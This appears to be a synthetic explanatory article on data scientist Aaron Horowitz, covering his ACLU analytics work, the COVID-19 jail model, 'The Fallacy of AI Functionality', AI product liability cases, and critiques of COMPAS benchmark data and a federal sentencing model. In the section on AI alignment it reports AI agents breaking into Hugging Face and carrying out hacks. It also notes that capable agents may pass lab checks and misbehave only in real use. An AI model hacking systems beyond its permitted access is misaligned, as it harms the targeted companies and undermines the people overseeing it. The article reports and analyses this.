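# Aaron Horowitz: career, ACLU analytics work and research on algorithmic harms

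## From McKinsey to the ACLU: education, career and the analytics team

Aaron Horowitz is a data scientist who spent almost six years at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and co-wrote several papers on algorithms that governments use to make decisions about people. The best known, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), argues that many AI systems now in use do not work. Horowitz wrote it with Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, I. Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University and Andrew Selbst, a law scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles. The other papers deal mostly with tools that score defendants, prisoners and families.

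Companies and public agencies now use such systems to make decisions that can change a person's life. Ijeoma Mbamalu, the ACLU's Chief Technology Officer, listed examples in *As AI Gains Power, We Must Push for Guardrails* (2025): who gets a job or a grant, who receives social services, who leaves prison on parole, and which families child welfare agencies investigate. Before Horowitz came to these questions, he had built machine learning models for government clients, some of them in criminal justice.

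### Education and the years at McKinsey

The fullest account of Horowitz's career is *Aaron Horowitz*, an undated profile on The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts. It lists a dual bachelor's degree in economics and psychology from the University of Rochester, then undated jobs at Rochester General Hospital and at Nunwood, a customer research consultancy. Horowitz joined the management consultancy McKinsey & Company in September 2012, moved to the ACLU in July 2018, and left in May 2024 to become vice president of data and analytics at Mon Ami, a company that makes software for agencies serving older and disabled people.

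First-hand sources support the McKinsey and ACLU jobs. Horowitz was still describing the McKinsey work in early 2018, the ACLU credited Horowitz by name in April 2020, and the 2022 paper lists an ACLU email address. The Org is the only source for the exact months, the degree, the two early jobs and the move to Mon Ami. Its profile is unlikely to have confused two people of the same name, since its description of the McKinsey work, building up the analytics skills of public sector clients, closely matches Horowitz's own.

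That description accompanies a talk for the 2018 conference of RStudio, a company that makes tools for the statistical programming language R. Horowitz (2018), in *Achieving impact with advanced analytics*, reported spending the previous five years on the public sector, leading technical teams and teaching clients' data scientists in criminal justice, public finance and social services. Within McKinsey, Horowitz also led work on a set of software packages for the firm's analysts and trained consultants to become "analytics translators", business staff who support the data science process without being data scientists.

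The talk was about getting people to use predictive models. McKinsey's clients wanted to predict, for example, which hospital patients would soon be readmitted or which bank accounts money launderers were using. According to the abstract, an interesting finding often became a real improvement only when front-line staff changed what they did each day. Horowitz proposed using R to build applications together with the people who would use them, and to explain opaque models with charts and stories.

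A consultant in that position mostly assumes that the model is worth adopting. The abstract treats users' resistance as a problem to overcome and says little about cases where a caseworker or a judge might be right to resist. The 2022 paper starts with the earlier question of whether the system works at all. This difference doesn't establish that Horowitz had a change of mind, since a conference abstract is a short advertisement for a talk and Horowitz may well have tested models rigorously at McKinsey. But the McKinsey work did give Horowitz firsthand knowledge of how a predictive tool reaches a government office.

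### The ACLU and its analytics department

For more than a century, the ACLU has used lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns to defend the rights guaranteed by the US Constitution and laws. *Deputy Chief Information and Security Officer* (2022), an ACLU job advertisement from that October, put the national staff at more than 550. The organisation also has 53 affiliates across the country.

Its analysts served nearly every part of that structure. The ACLU's *Director of Affiliate Analytics*, an undated advertisement for a post in the department, describes social science research for litigation and advocacy, reporting for fundraising, and upkeep of the organisation's data systems. The methods ranged from descriptive counts to causal inference, techniques for estimating what a policy changed. The department also pressed governments and companies to be open about their data and helped set the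 ACLU's own standards for fairness in algorithms. According to The Org, Horowitz headed a team of about 25, which would be a little under five percent of the ACLU's 2022 national staff.

The legal work had its own director, Brooke Madubuonwu, who trained in epidemiology and microbiology. According to the Tech Policy Press profile *Brooke Madubuonwu*, she led a group of political scientists, researchers and data scientists that supported dozens of civil rights lawsuits, including some that the ACLU won at the Supreme Court. The profile does not mention Horowitz, so it is poor evidence of what he personally did in litigation.

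Another colleague, Marissa Gerchick, specialised in what the ACLU calls algorithmic justice. According to her ACLU biography, she had previously analysed algorithmic tools in government at Stanford's Computational Policy Lab and held a fellowship with the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Her ACLU articles covered facial recognition, algorithm audits and a Pennsylvania county's child welfare tool, which is also the subject of one of Horowitz's papers.

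Much of the department's work had nothing to do with algorithms in government. The ACLU's technology and analytics blog split its review of 2021 into two parts, one on legal and advocacy analysis and the other on supporters and fundraising. *Any Giving Tuesday*, by ACLU data analyst Gillian Eigo, is an example of the fundraising work. Eigo looked at supporters whom the organisation had reached online around the time of the family separation crisis at the US border. They gave on Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charity appeals, at three times the rate of other supporters who had come in through digital channels, even though press coverage of the crisis had peaked about six months before.

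The analytics team also did opinion research. A job notice circulated by Queens College, CUNY, *Survey Analyst Opportunity at the ACLU*, describes designing questionnaires and analysing public opinion surveys, with the results going to fundraisers, lawyers, campaigners and press staff.

### Chief data scientist

Horowitz was the ACLU's chief data scientist, at least in 2020. An article that April on the ACLU of Florida's website gives him that title and names him as one of two people who led an analysis of COVID-19 in jails. Lucia Tian, who signed the article as Chief Analytics Officer, held the more senior post at the time.

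Tian had also come from McKinsey, where she helped build the firm's public sector analytics practice. According to her speaker biography for WiDS Charlotte, a data science conference, she led the ACLU's whole Data & Analytics department and helped guide its policies on data and AI. She was still writing the department's public updates in November 2021. Her ACLU profile now lists her as the former Chief Analytics Officer but does not say when she left.

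The Org's "team of approximately 25" could therefore mean either that Horowitz managed that many people under Tian or ran the department for a time after she left. The second reading is a guess, though it would explain why someone might remember Horowitz as the chief of analytics.

The structure changed in December 2022, when Ijeoma Mbamalu joined as Chief Technology and Analytics Officer, a post that put analytics, technology and products under one person. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Ijeoma Mbamalu* uses the shorter title of Chief Technology Officer, but the duties it lists still include social science research and audits in support of legal action. Horowitz therefore probably worked somewhere below her during his last year and a half at the ACLU, although the reporting line is not on record.

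The merger was still in place when the ACLU later advertised for a *Data Scientist II, Natural Language Processing (NLP) Specialist*. The advertisement describes Analytics as a division of the Technology Department, next to Product & Engineering. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Ranya Ahmed* lists Ahmed as Head of Analytics, but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether Ahmed directly succeeded Horowitz.

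### The model of COVID-19 in jails

Outside the computer science papers, the ACLU credits Horowitz most clearly with the jail analysis of April 2020. The ACLU's *New Model Shows COVID-19 Death Toll is 100,000 Higher Than Current Projections* (2020) says that Nina Fefferman of the University of Tennessee, Eric Lofgren of Washington State University and Kristian Lum of the University of Pennsylvania developed the original model. Horowitz and Madubuonwu collaborated with them and then led the ACLU's national analysis.

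The academics began with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has about 1.2 million residents and some 2,500 people in jail. Their model groups everyone by health (susceptible, exposed, infected, under medical care, recovered or dead) and by place (the community, arrest processing, court or jail). Equations set the rate at which people move between these groups. In the final version, police arrest about 100 people a day. Roughly 60 go home after processing and 40 enter the jail, where the average stay is 62 days. Jail staff go home after every shift. Each of these movements can carry the virus into or out of the jail, so an outbreak there adds to deaths in the community.

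The size of the projected harm depends heavily on how crowded the jail is. In the model, people in jail have three times as many contacts as people in the community, and people in processing or at court have six times as many. The modellers chose those multiples based on qualitative evidence about conditions in jails, so the projection also depends partly on their judgement.

For the national version, the ACLU used data from more than 1,200 jail systems, whose surrounding communities hold 90 percent of the US population. If a model without jails predicted 100,000 deaths, the ACLU's would predict about 200,000. The ACLU's model projected that halving arrests would save 12,000 lives in jails and 47,000 in the surrounding communities. Ending arrests for all but the most serious five percent of crimes and doubling the rate at which jails released people would save 23,000 lives in jails and 76,000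 in the communities. In both cases, most of the people saved were never in jail, which was useful to a campaign that had to persuade governors and sheriffs worried about the wider public.

The numbers were projections published by an organisation that already wanted fewer people in jail. Roll Call's *COVID-19 spread in jails could increase death toll, ACLU warns* (2020) reported them the day they were published, as a challenge to the models that the Trump administration was promoting. Fefferman and Lofgren also acted as unpaid expert witnesses in court cases that relied on the results. The project was fairly typical of the department's work, in which outside academics supplied the specialist method and ACLU analysts turned it into evidence for a campaign.

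### What a risk assessment instrument does

The jail model estimates how different policies would affect a population, but most of Horowitz's other papers concern models that score one person at a time. A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that scores how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, which in criminal justice is usually recidivism, a return to crime.

A hypothetical county wants help deciding whom to release before trial. Its analysts study the records of people it released in earlier years and find that police rearrested young people and those with longer arrest records more often than others. The analysts assign two points to anyone under 25 and one point for each earlier arrest, up to four. Police rearrested 40 percent of past defendants with five points. When a 22-year-old with three earlier arrests comes to court, the tool adds up five points and shows the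 judge a 40 percent risk, or perhaps only the words "high risk".

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on several decisions. Somebody chose to call 40 percent high. If the judge detains everyone with five points, the old records suggest that 60 of every 100 people detained would not have been rearrested. The county records only arrests, so arrest serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for crime, which nobody can observe directly. Arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law. Real instruments use more data and better statistics, but their designers face the same choices. Some instruments predict other outcomes, such as whether a child will later enter foster care.

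### The papers

The entry *Aaron Horowitz* in the online bibliography csauthors lists at least six computer science papers from 2021 to 2023. Four appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on the social effects of algorithms. Two FAccT papers are listed without titles. The 2022 one fits *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, but the 2023 one remains unidentified. The count excludes the jail research because it is epidemiology.

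- 2021: *It's COMPASlicated*, at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, on the use of criminal justice data to test fairness methods. The title plays on COMPAS, a commercial recidivism tool.
- 2022: *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, at FAccT.
- 2022: *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, at FAccT, on a model that scores the risk the federal sentencing system poses to defendants.
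- 2023: *The Devil is in the Details*, at FAccT, on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which scores families reported to the county's child welfare hotline.
- 2023: *Challenge Accepted?*, at the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, on a recidivism forecasting competition that the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held in 2021.
- 2023: a further FAccT paper, title unknown.

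## The Fallacy of AI Functionality: the argument that many systems do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* begins, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." The paper makes a claim about AI products in general, whereas most of Horowitz's papers critique a single tool or dataset.

Horowitz's three co-authors came from computer science and law. Raji, a doctoral student, was known for audits of commercial face-analysis software. Kumar, also a doctoral student, had criticised a popular method for explaining what models do. Selbst had written about how US discrimination law applies to data mining.

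### The functionality assumption

A city might consider buying software that flags welfare applications for fraud. Its council asks whether the software treats racial groups equally, whether it can explain its decisions and whether applicants can appeal. These questions are sensible, but they all assume that the software can detect fraud. Software that flags people more or less at random could have equal error rates across groups and still be useless.

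The four authors call this unstated premise the functionality assumption. Vendors have an obvious reason to encourage it. The authors complain that scholars, journalists and policymakers share it, and so propose "ethical" or value-aligned AI without first asking whether a given system has any benefits to weigh against its harms.

Functionality here means roughly that a system does the job it is sold or used for. The authors admit that no single definition is complete. For example, an agency may buy a tool to find the neediest families and then value it because it cuts the caseload, so whether the tool works depends on which purpose it is judged against.

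### From 800 incidents to a taxonomy

To find out how systems fail, the authors used AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies that draws mainly on press reports. Of its more than 800 entries, they kept those in which the technology was supposed to be AI or otherwise data-driven and the harm came from a failure of the technology itself. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They divided up the cases, tagged each with a cause of failure, met to merge and regroup the tags, and repeated the process until they had ten types of failure in four families.

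| Family | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | The task makes no sense, such as reading criminality from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Nobody has data that measure the thing to be predicted |
| Engineering failures | Design | Developers choose the wrong target, inputs or trade-offs |
| | Implementation | Developers carry out a reasonable plan badly |
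| | Missing safety features | Developers foresee an error but add no safeguard |
| Failures after deployment | Robustness | Real conditions differ from those in development |
| | Adversarial attack | Somebody deliberately makes the system fail |
| | Unanticipated interaction | Users do something that the designers did not plan for |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | The seller makes untrue claims |
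| | Misrepresented capabilities | The seller leaves users with a wrong idea of what the system does and how to use it |

The sample cannot show how common these failures are. Reporters write about failures with an identifiable victim or an embarrassed company, and they rarely cover a scheduling program that wastes staff time or a model that does its job. The repository also does not count the systems in use, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The word "often" in the paper's first sentence is therefore based on the number and variety of the examples. They are enough to show that nobody should presume a system works, but not that most systems fail.

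### One case from each family

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, as its example of a practically impossible task. Police crime records, like the arrest data behind risk scores, depend partly on where officers patrol. A model that learns from these records can send patrols back to the same streets, where officers record more offences, which appears to confirm the forecast. "Impossible" may be too strong for offences such as car theft, which owners usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. The objection is much more convincing for drug offences, which the police mostly find by looking for them.

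Idaho's Medicaid formula is an engineering failure, because it was possible to estimate a care budget from a person's needs but the state did it badly. In 2011 Idaho began using the formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some people's budgets then dropped sharply. The ACLU of Idaho sued, and it emerged that the state's analysts had discarded about two thirds of their records because of errors before fitting the formula to the rest. A federal judge later held that the state had violated the recipients' right to due process.

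After deploying face recognition, Las Vegas police ran it on images that their own records described as "non-suitable" in almost half of one year's searches. Poor images make false matches more likely, so the department would still have got bad leads even if the vendor had built an accurate matcher. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" therefore counts users' behaviour as part of whether a system functions.

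Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, illustrates a failure of communication. In 2018 the ACLU used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the ACLU's 80 percent confidence threshold was too low for police work. But 80 percent was the default setting, so a police department that didn't change it would have used the same threshold.

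Two of these four examples come from lawsuits and campaigns by the ACLU, Horowitz's employer. Both are sound, but they also show that the ACLU helped produce the public record of failures the paper draws on.

### Old law for faulty products

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" makes the practical point that the law has long dealt with products that do not work. A court must choose among competing definitions of fairness before it can decide whether an algorithm is fair, but it can rely on a long line of earlier cases to decide whether a product does what its seller promised.

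Consumer protection law is the most direct route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which include advertising an accuracy that a tool doesn't have. Warranty law covers the seller's explicit promises and, in many sales, an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. For the tools Horowitz studied, however, both routes mainly protect the buyer, which is usually a public agency. The person who loses a benefit or stays in jail has no contract with the vendor.

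Discrimination law is more useful to that person. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer whose hiring test rejects far more Black applicants than white ones must show that the test serves a business necessity. That defence fails if the test does not predict who will do the job well, so a plaintiff can win a bias case by showing that the test does not work.

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledged in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict.

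### Verdicts and settlements since 2022

The closest thing to a counterexample is a case involving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. In April 2019 the driver, George McGee, bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman and severely injuring her boyfriend, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a Miami jury became the first to find Autopilot defective, according to Law360. The jurors held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the $243 million verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

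Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court. In July the U.S. Chamber, a business lobby, asked that court to throw the verdict out, arguing in part that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard (U.S. Chamber, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). In the paper's terms, this is a dispute about missing safety features.

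It is harder to decide whether software alone is a product than whether a car is. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. The court rejected its motion to dismiss in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury applied that distinction, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

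Larger tests are pending in California, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

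Two other decisions in 2026 went against technology companies on different grounds. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a California jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, after a woman said that using social media as a child had addicted her. Unlike strict liability, negligence requires proof of carelessness. In June a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The ruling is closer to holding a publisher liable for its words, but it also makes it harder for a company to sell an unreliable system and rely on customers to check its output.

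As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no product liability verdict against a stand-alone AI product. The 2022 statement therefore still seems to hold for stand-alone software, but the Tesla verdict, if it survives the appeal, makes it outdated for software inside a machine.

### The European directive and its gaps

The European Union has settled liability for defective software by legislation, while American courts are deciding it case by case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must first write it into national law, and only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman,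 Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

Several of its rules would help a claimant who cannot see inside an algorithm. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

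The directive helps the people in Horowitz's papers much less. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. A disabled person whose care budget falls, or a suspect whom police arrest after a false match, has no claim for the lost money or liberty alone. The directive also defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a useless tool is not necessarily defective. But if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect.

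The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would simply blame the manufacturer. This comparison is very close to the 2022 paper's argument. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

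### Is fear of losing control premature?

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also finds the functionality assumption in AI alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that worrying about badly specified goals presumes that the industry can already get a system to carry out any clearly stated goal. Because the industry often cannot, the paper calls fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature".

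Others thought so too. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the computer scientist Michael Littman's opinion that studying the safety of artificial general intelligence is futile before anyone understands what such a system would be. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, questioned in June 2023 how much attention the subject deserved. A month earlier, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who takes the danger seriously, had said he was leaving Google.

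The inference was weak even in 2022. The paper's evidence comes from products in use between 2012 and 2021, many of them fairly simple statistical models. Idaho's failure to build a sound budget formula is little evidence of what a well-funded laboratory might build a few years later. It is also awkward to criticize research as "premature" when it may need years to produce a usable safeguard.

The claim no longer holds for the most advanced systems, which can now do far more than anything on sale in 2022. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents, Stanciuc reports, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. US senators of both parties want makers and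 users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A break-in is far less serious than a permanent loss of human control, and it does not prove the worst forecasts, but nobody can now dismiss the concern by saying the systems are too incompetent to cause such trouble.

One could keep much of the paper's framework by giving up this passage and defining functionality as doing the job a system is sold or used for. A capable agent that pursues the wrong goal would then also count as not functioning. The taxonomy already covers this case, since its design failures include choosing the wrong target. Monroy reaches a similar position from trial practice in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, which suggests that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence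 of inadequate safeguards.

Some safety researchers have in effect adopted this view. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) reproduces the paper's taxonomy in its chapter on malfunctions, which also covers loss of control. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple idea that AI safety includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, a definition that would cover *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*.

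This reply is limited because the two kinds of failure need different tests. An agency can expose an incompetent risk score by checking its predictions against what later happened. A capable AI agent may pass every laboratory check and misbehave only when it has real tools and access. The interim report warns more generally that some functionality problems appear only in realistic use. Whether it works is still a good first question about an advanced agent, but a favourable answer settles less than it would for a budget formula.

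The warning in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* still applies to the tools that public agencies buy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, so progress at the leading laboratories may not reach a county office for years. Some of the failures would also persist even with a much better model. No amount of computing power can supply data on crimes that nobody recorded, and a strong face recognition system can still return a bad match if an officer gives it a bad photograph.

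No published reply to the paper's passage on alignment has come to light. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) attributes a similar but more general complaint to alignment researchers, that critics dismiss future uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and use labels such as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on the industry's own exaggerations. Bristow and colleagues think the two sides disagree mainly because they differ on how likely out-of-control AI is, and find that both support many of the same policies. Horowitz does not seem to have commented publicly on AI safety since the paper appeared, so it is unknown whether the events of 2026 have changed Horowitz's mind.

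## Risk scores in the courts: the COMPAS data and a model that favours defendants

Testing a risk assessment instrument requires records of what later happened to the people it scored. Computer scientists who study fairness have often used records from Broward County, Florida, where the commercial recidivism tool COMPAS scored defendants in 2013 and 2014. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that these data are poorly suited to testing fairness methods. Horowitz was one of eight authors but probably did not lead the work, because the last five names, including Horowitz's, are in alphabetical order.

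### How one county's records became a benchmark

The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data by matching COMPAS scores to public criminal records using names and dates of birth, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). In 2016 it reported that the tool's mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as lower risk, according to the summary in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

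The tool's maker, Northpointe, had prioritised a different kind of fairness called calibration, which means that a given score carries the same chance of rearrest for everyone. An invented example shows why the two conflict. A tool gives only high scores, which mean a 60 percent chance of rearrest, and low scores, which mean 20 percent. In group A, 75 of 100 people score high. Police rearrest 50 people, and 30 of the other 50 had high scores, so the false positive rate is 60 percent. In group B, 25 of 100 people score high. Police rearrest 30, and 10 of the other 70 had high scores, so the false positive rate is about 14 percent. Each score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to have a high score.

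According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, established this conflict in papers that used COMPAS as their case study. Later researchers also had practical reasons to choose COMPAS. The data are free, describe real people and include their race and sex. Bao and colleagues explain that authors sometimes add an experiment in the week or less that a conference gives them to answer reviewers, so they favour data they can download at once. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, reviewers expect later papers to report results on it too.

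By 2019 COMPAS was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 30 software fairness studies that used it.

### What is wrong with the data

Bao and colleagues first point out that COMPAS data record rearrest, which is only a proxy for crime. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest 30 of them in one neighbourhood and 15 in the other. A tool that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the first neighbourhood twice as risky, and a researcher who had only the arrest data could not detect the mistake. Arrests for violent crime, which some criminologists have hoped would be a better measure, also vary with race.

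Other pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, which courts often call "flight risk". Many people miss court because of work, transport or childcare. A text message reminder or bus fare might help them, but a tool that groups them with people who flee gives a judge no reason to offer either.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) accepts that choosing what to predict is a value judgement, but points out that the gap between what COMPAS measures and what courts want to know is a matter of fact, whatever one's politics.

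ProPublica also made a processing error. It meant to study people whom it could follow for two years, but Barenstein found that it applied this rule only to those who had not reoffended. It therefore kept too many recidivists, which inflated the recidivism rate. The two-year period is also a problem because it includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, and a pretrial tool is supposed to predict only what happens before then.

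The information about race is also unreliable. COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and has no category for Pacific Islanders. In another set of justice records that Bao and colleagues cite, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had described as Black. Past arrests, a standard input, can mean different things for different people. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that she could learn almost nothing about a Black client from three earlier arrests, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, while three arrests of a white man suggested serious trouble.

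Nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have been rearrested if released. The data therefore leave out many of the people judges considered most dangerous. If judges detain one racial group more readily, the data leave out more of that group.

### From a fair score to a fair decision

Even perfect data would not show what happens in a courtroom, because a judge can ignore the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes a study of Virginia, where judges at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but later relied on it less. Bao and colleagues cite some studies suggesting that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

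Local officials also decide what a score means. Across tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" person ranges from 10 to 42 percent. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a popular pretrial tool, in 2015, the county recommended detention for people with the highest score, although the tool's guidelines prohibit this use.

A reasonable reply is that courts without algorithms have the same problems. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) notes that bail and sentencing rules also rely on arrest records, and that some places adopted risk tools to replace cash bail, which is widely seen as unfair to the poor. Bao and colleagues accept that the important comparison is with the status quo or another workable alternative. But the COMPAS benchmark cannot provide that comparison, because it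 shows how an algorithm's scores relate to later arrests, not how judges would have acted with or without the scores.

### Researchers who kept using COMPAS

*Beyond Incompatibility* responds directly to the critique. It presents a method for adjusting scores to compromise between calibration and equal error rates. Its authors accept the concerns about COMPAS but still use the data "only as a technical comparison" with Kleinberg's earlier work, and claim no contribution to real criminal justice.

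The method changed the risk category only of people close to the cutoff, and accuracy for middling scores was so low that the authors recommended abandoning the COMPAS model: "It seems futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing." This is a little harsh, partly because they read a score of 1 or 10 as a near-certain prediction, but COMPAS scores are deciles, which rank people in tenths and are not probabilities. Even a good tool will be wrong about nearly half the people at its cutoff.

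The defence works for a narrow claim, such as that one algorithm equalises error rates better than another on the same dataset. Even then, a paper that compares only a few models may be reporting differences that are due to chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on COMPAS had very different error rates by group, and that averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percent.

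Other researchers have kept using COMPAS without such caution. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes it and similar benchmarks as needing no further cleaning and comprehensively representing real-world scenarios, almost exactly what Bao and colleagues had denied four years earlier. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) calls COMPAS well established, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also tests methods on it. Researchers now have more alternatives. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) offers a collection of 44 annotated datasets, and Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to test a method. They want those who use criminal justice data to work with people who know how the courts produced it, not to avoid such data altogether.

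### Predicting what the courts will do to a defendant

Horowitz followed roughly this advice in a second project. In *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) built a tool that predicts whether a federal judge will give someone an unusually long sentence. Mikaela Meyer was a doctoral student in statistics and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Co-author Erica Marshall, who runs the Idaho Justice Project, had represented poor clients at a federal public defender's office, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Erica Marshall*. The fourth author, Kristian Lum, had also worked on *It's COMPASlicated* and the jail model of COVID-19. She co-founded FAccT and is now at Google DeepMind, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Kristian Lum*.

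Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which assign points for the seriousness of the offence and the person's criminal history to produce a recommended range in months. The range was mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. In 2017 the US Sentencing Commission found that Black men received sentences 19.1 percent longer, on average, than white men in similar situations. Meyer and colleagues wanted to warn individual defendants before sentencing, whereas research of this kind measures disparities afterwards.

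They used JUSTFAIR, a public dataset that combines Sentencing Commission records with information about judges and courts. It covers about 600,000 sentences from 2001 to 2018, and they kept the 57,080 from 2016 and 2017. They trained their models on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

### Stage one: which sentences are unusually long?

Courts don't record which sentences were too long, so Meyer and colleagues had to estimate this with a separate model, whereas a tool that predicts rearrest can take its outcome from police records. The model uses only facts that a judge may legally consider, such as the offence, criminal history, guideline range and any mandatory minimum. For each combination of facts, it estimates the average sentence and how much sentences vary. It does this by adding up many small decision trees, which can capture complicated patterns that a straight line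 would miss.

The model assumes that sentences for legally identical cases follow a bell curve. Ninety percent of a bell curve lies below the average plus 1.28 times the spread, so the rule is:

cutoff = average sentence + 1.28 × spread

Any sentence above the cutoff counts as "especially lengthy". (The formula printed in the paper would put the cutoff below the average. This appears to be a misprint, since the text describes the 0.9 quantile.)

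A hypothetical defendant pleads guilty to a drug offence. For people with the same legally relevant facts, the model estimates an average sentence of 60 months, with a spread of 15 months. The cutoff is about 79 months, so a sentence of 84 months would be flagged and one of 75 would not.

Estimating a separate spread for each kind of case matters because short sentences vary much less than long ones. If one person got five years and everyone else with the same facts got one month, the five-year sentence should stand out. A model with a single spread for all cases could miss it and would flag far too many of the longest sentences.

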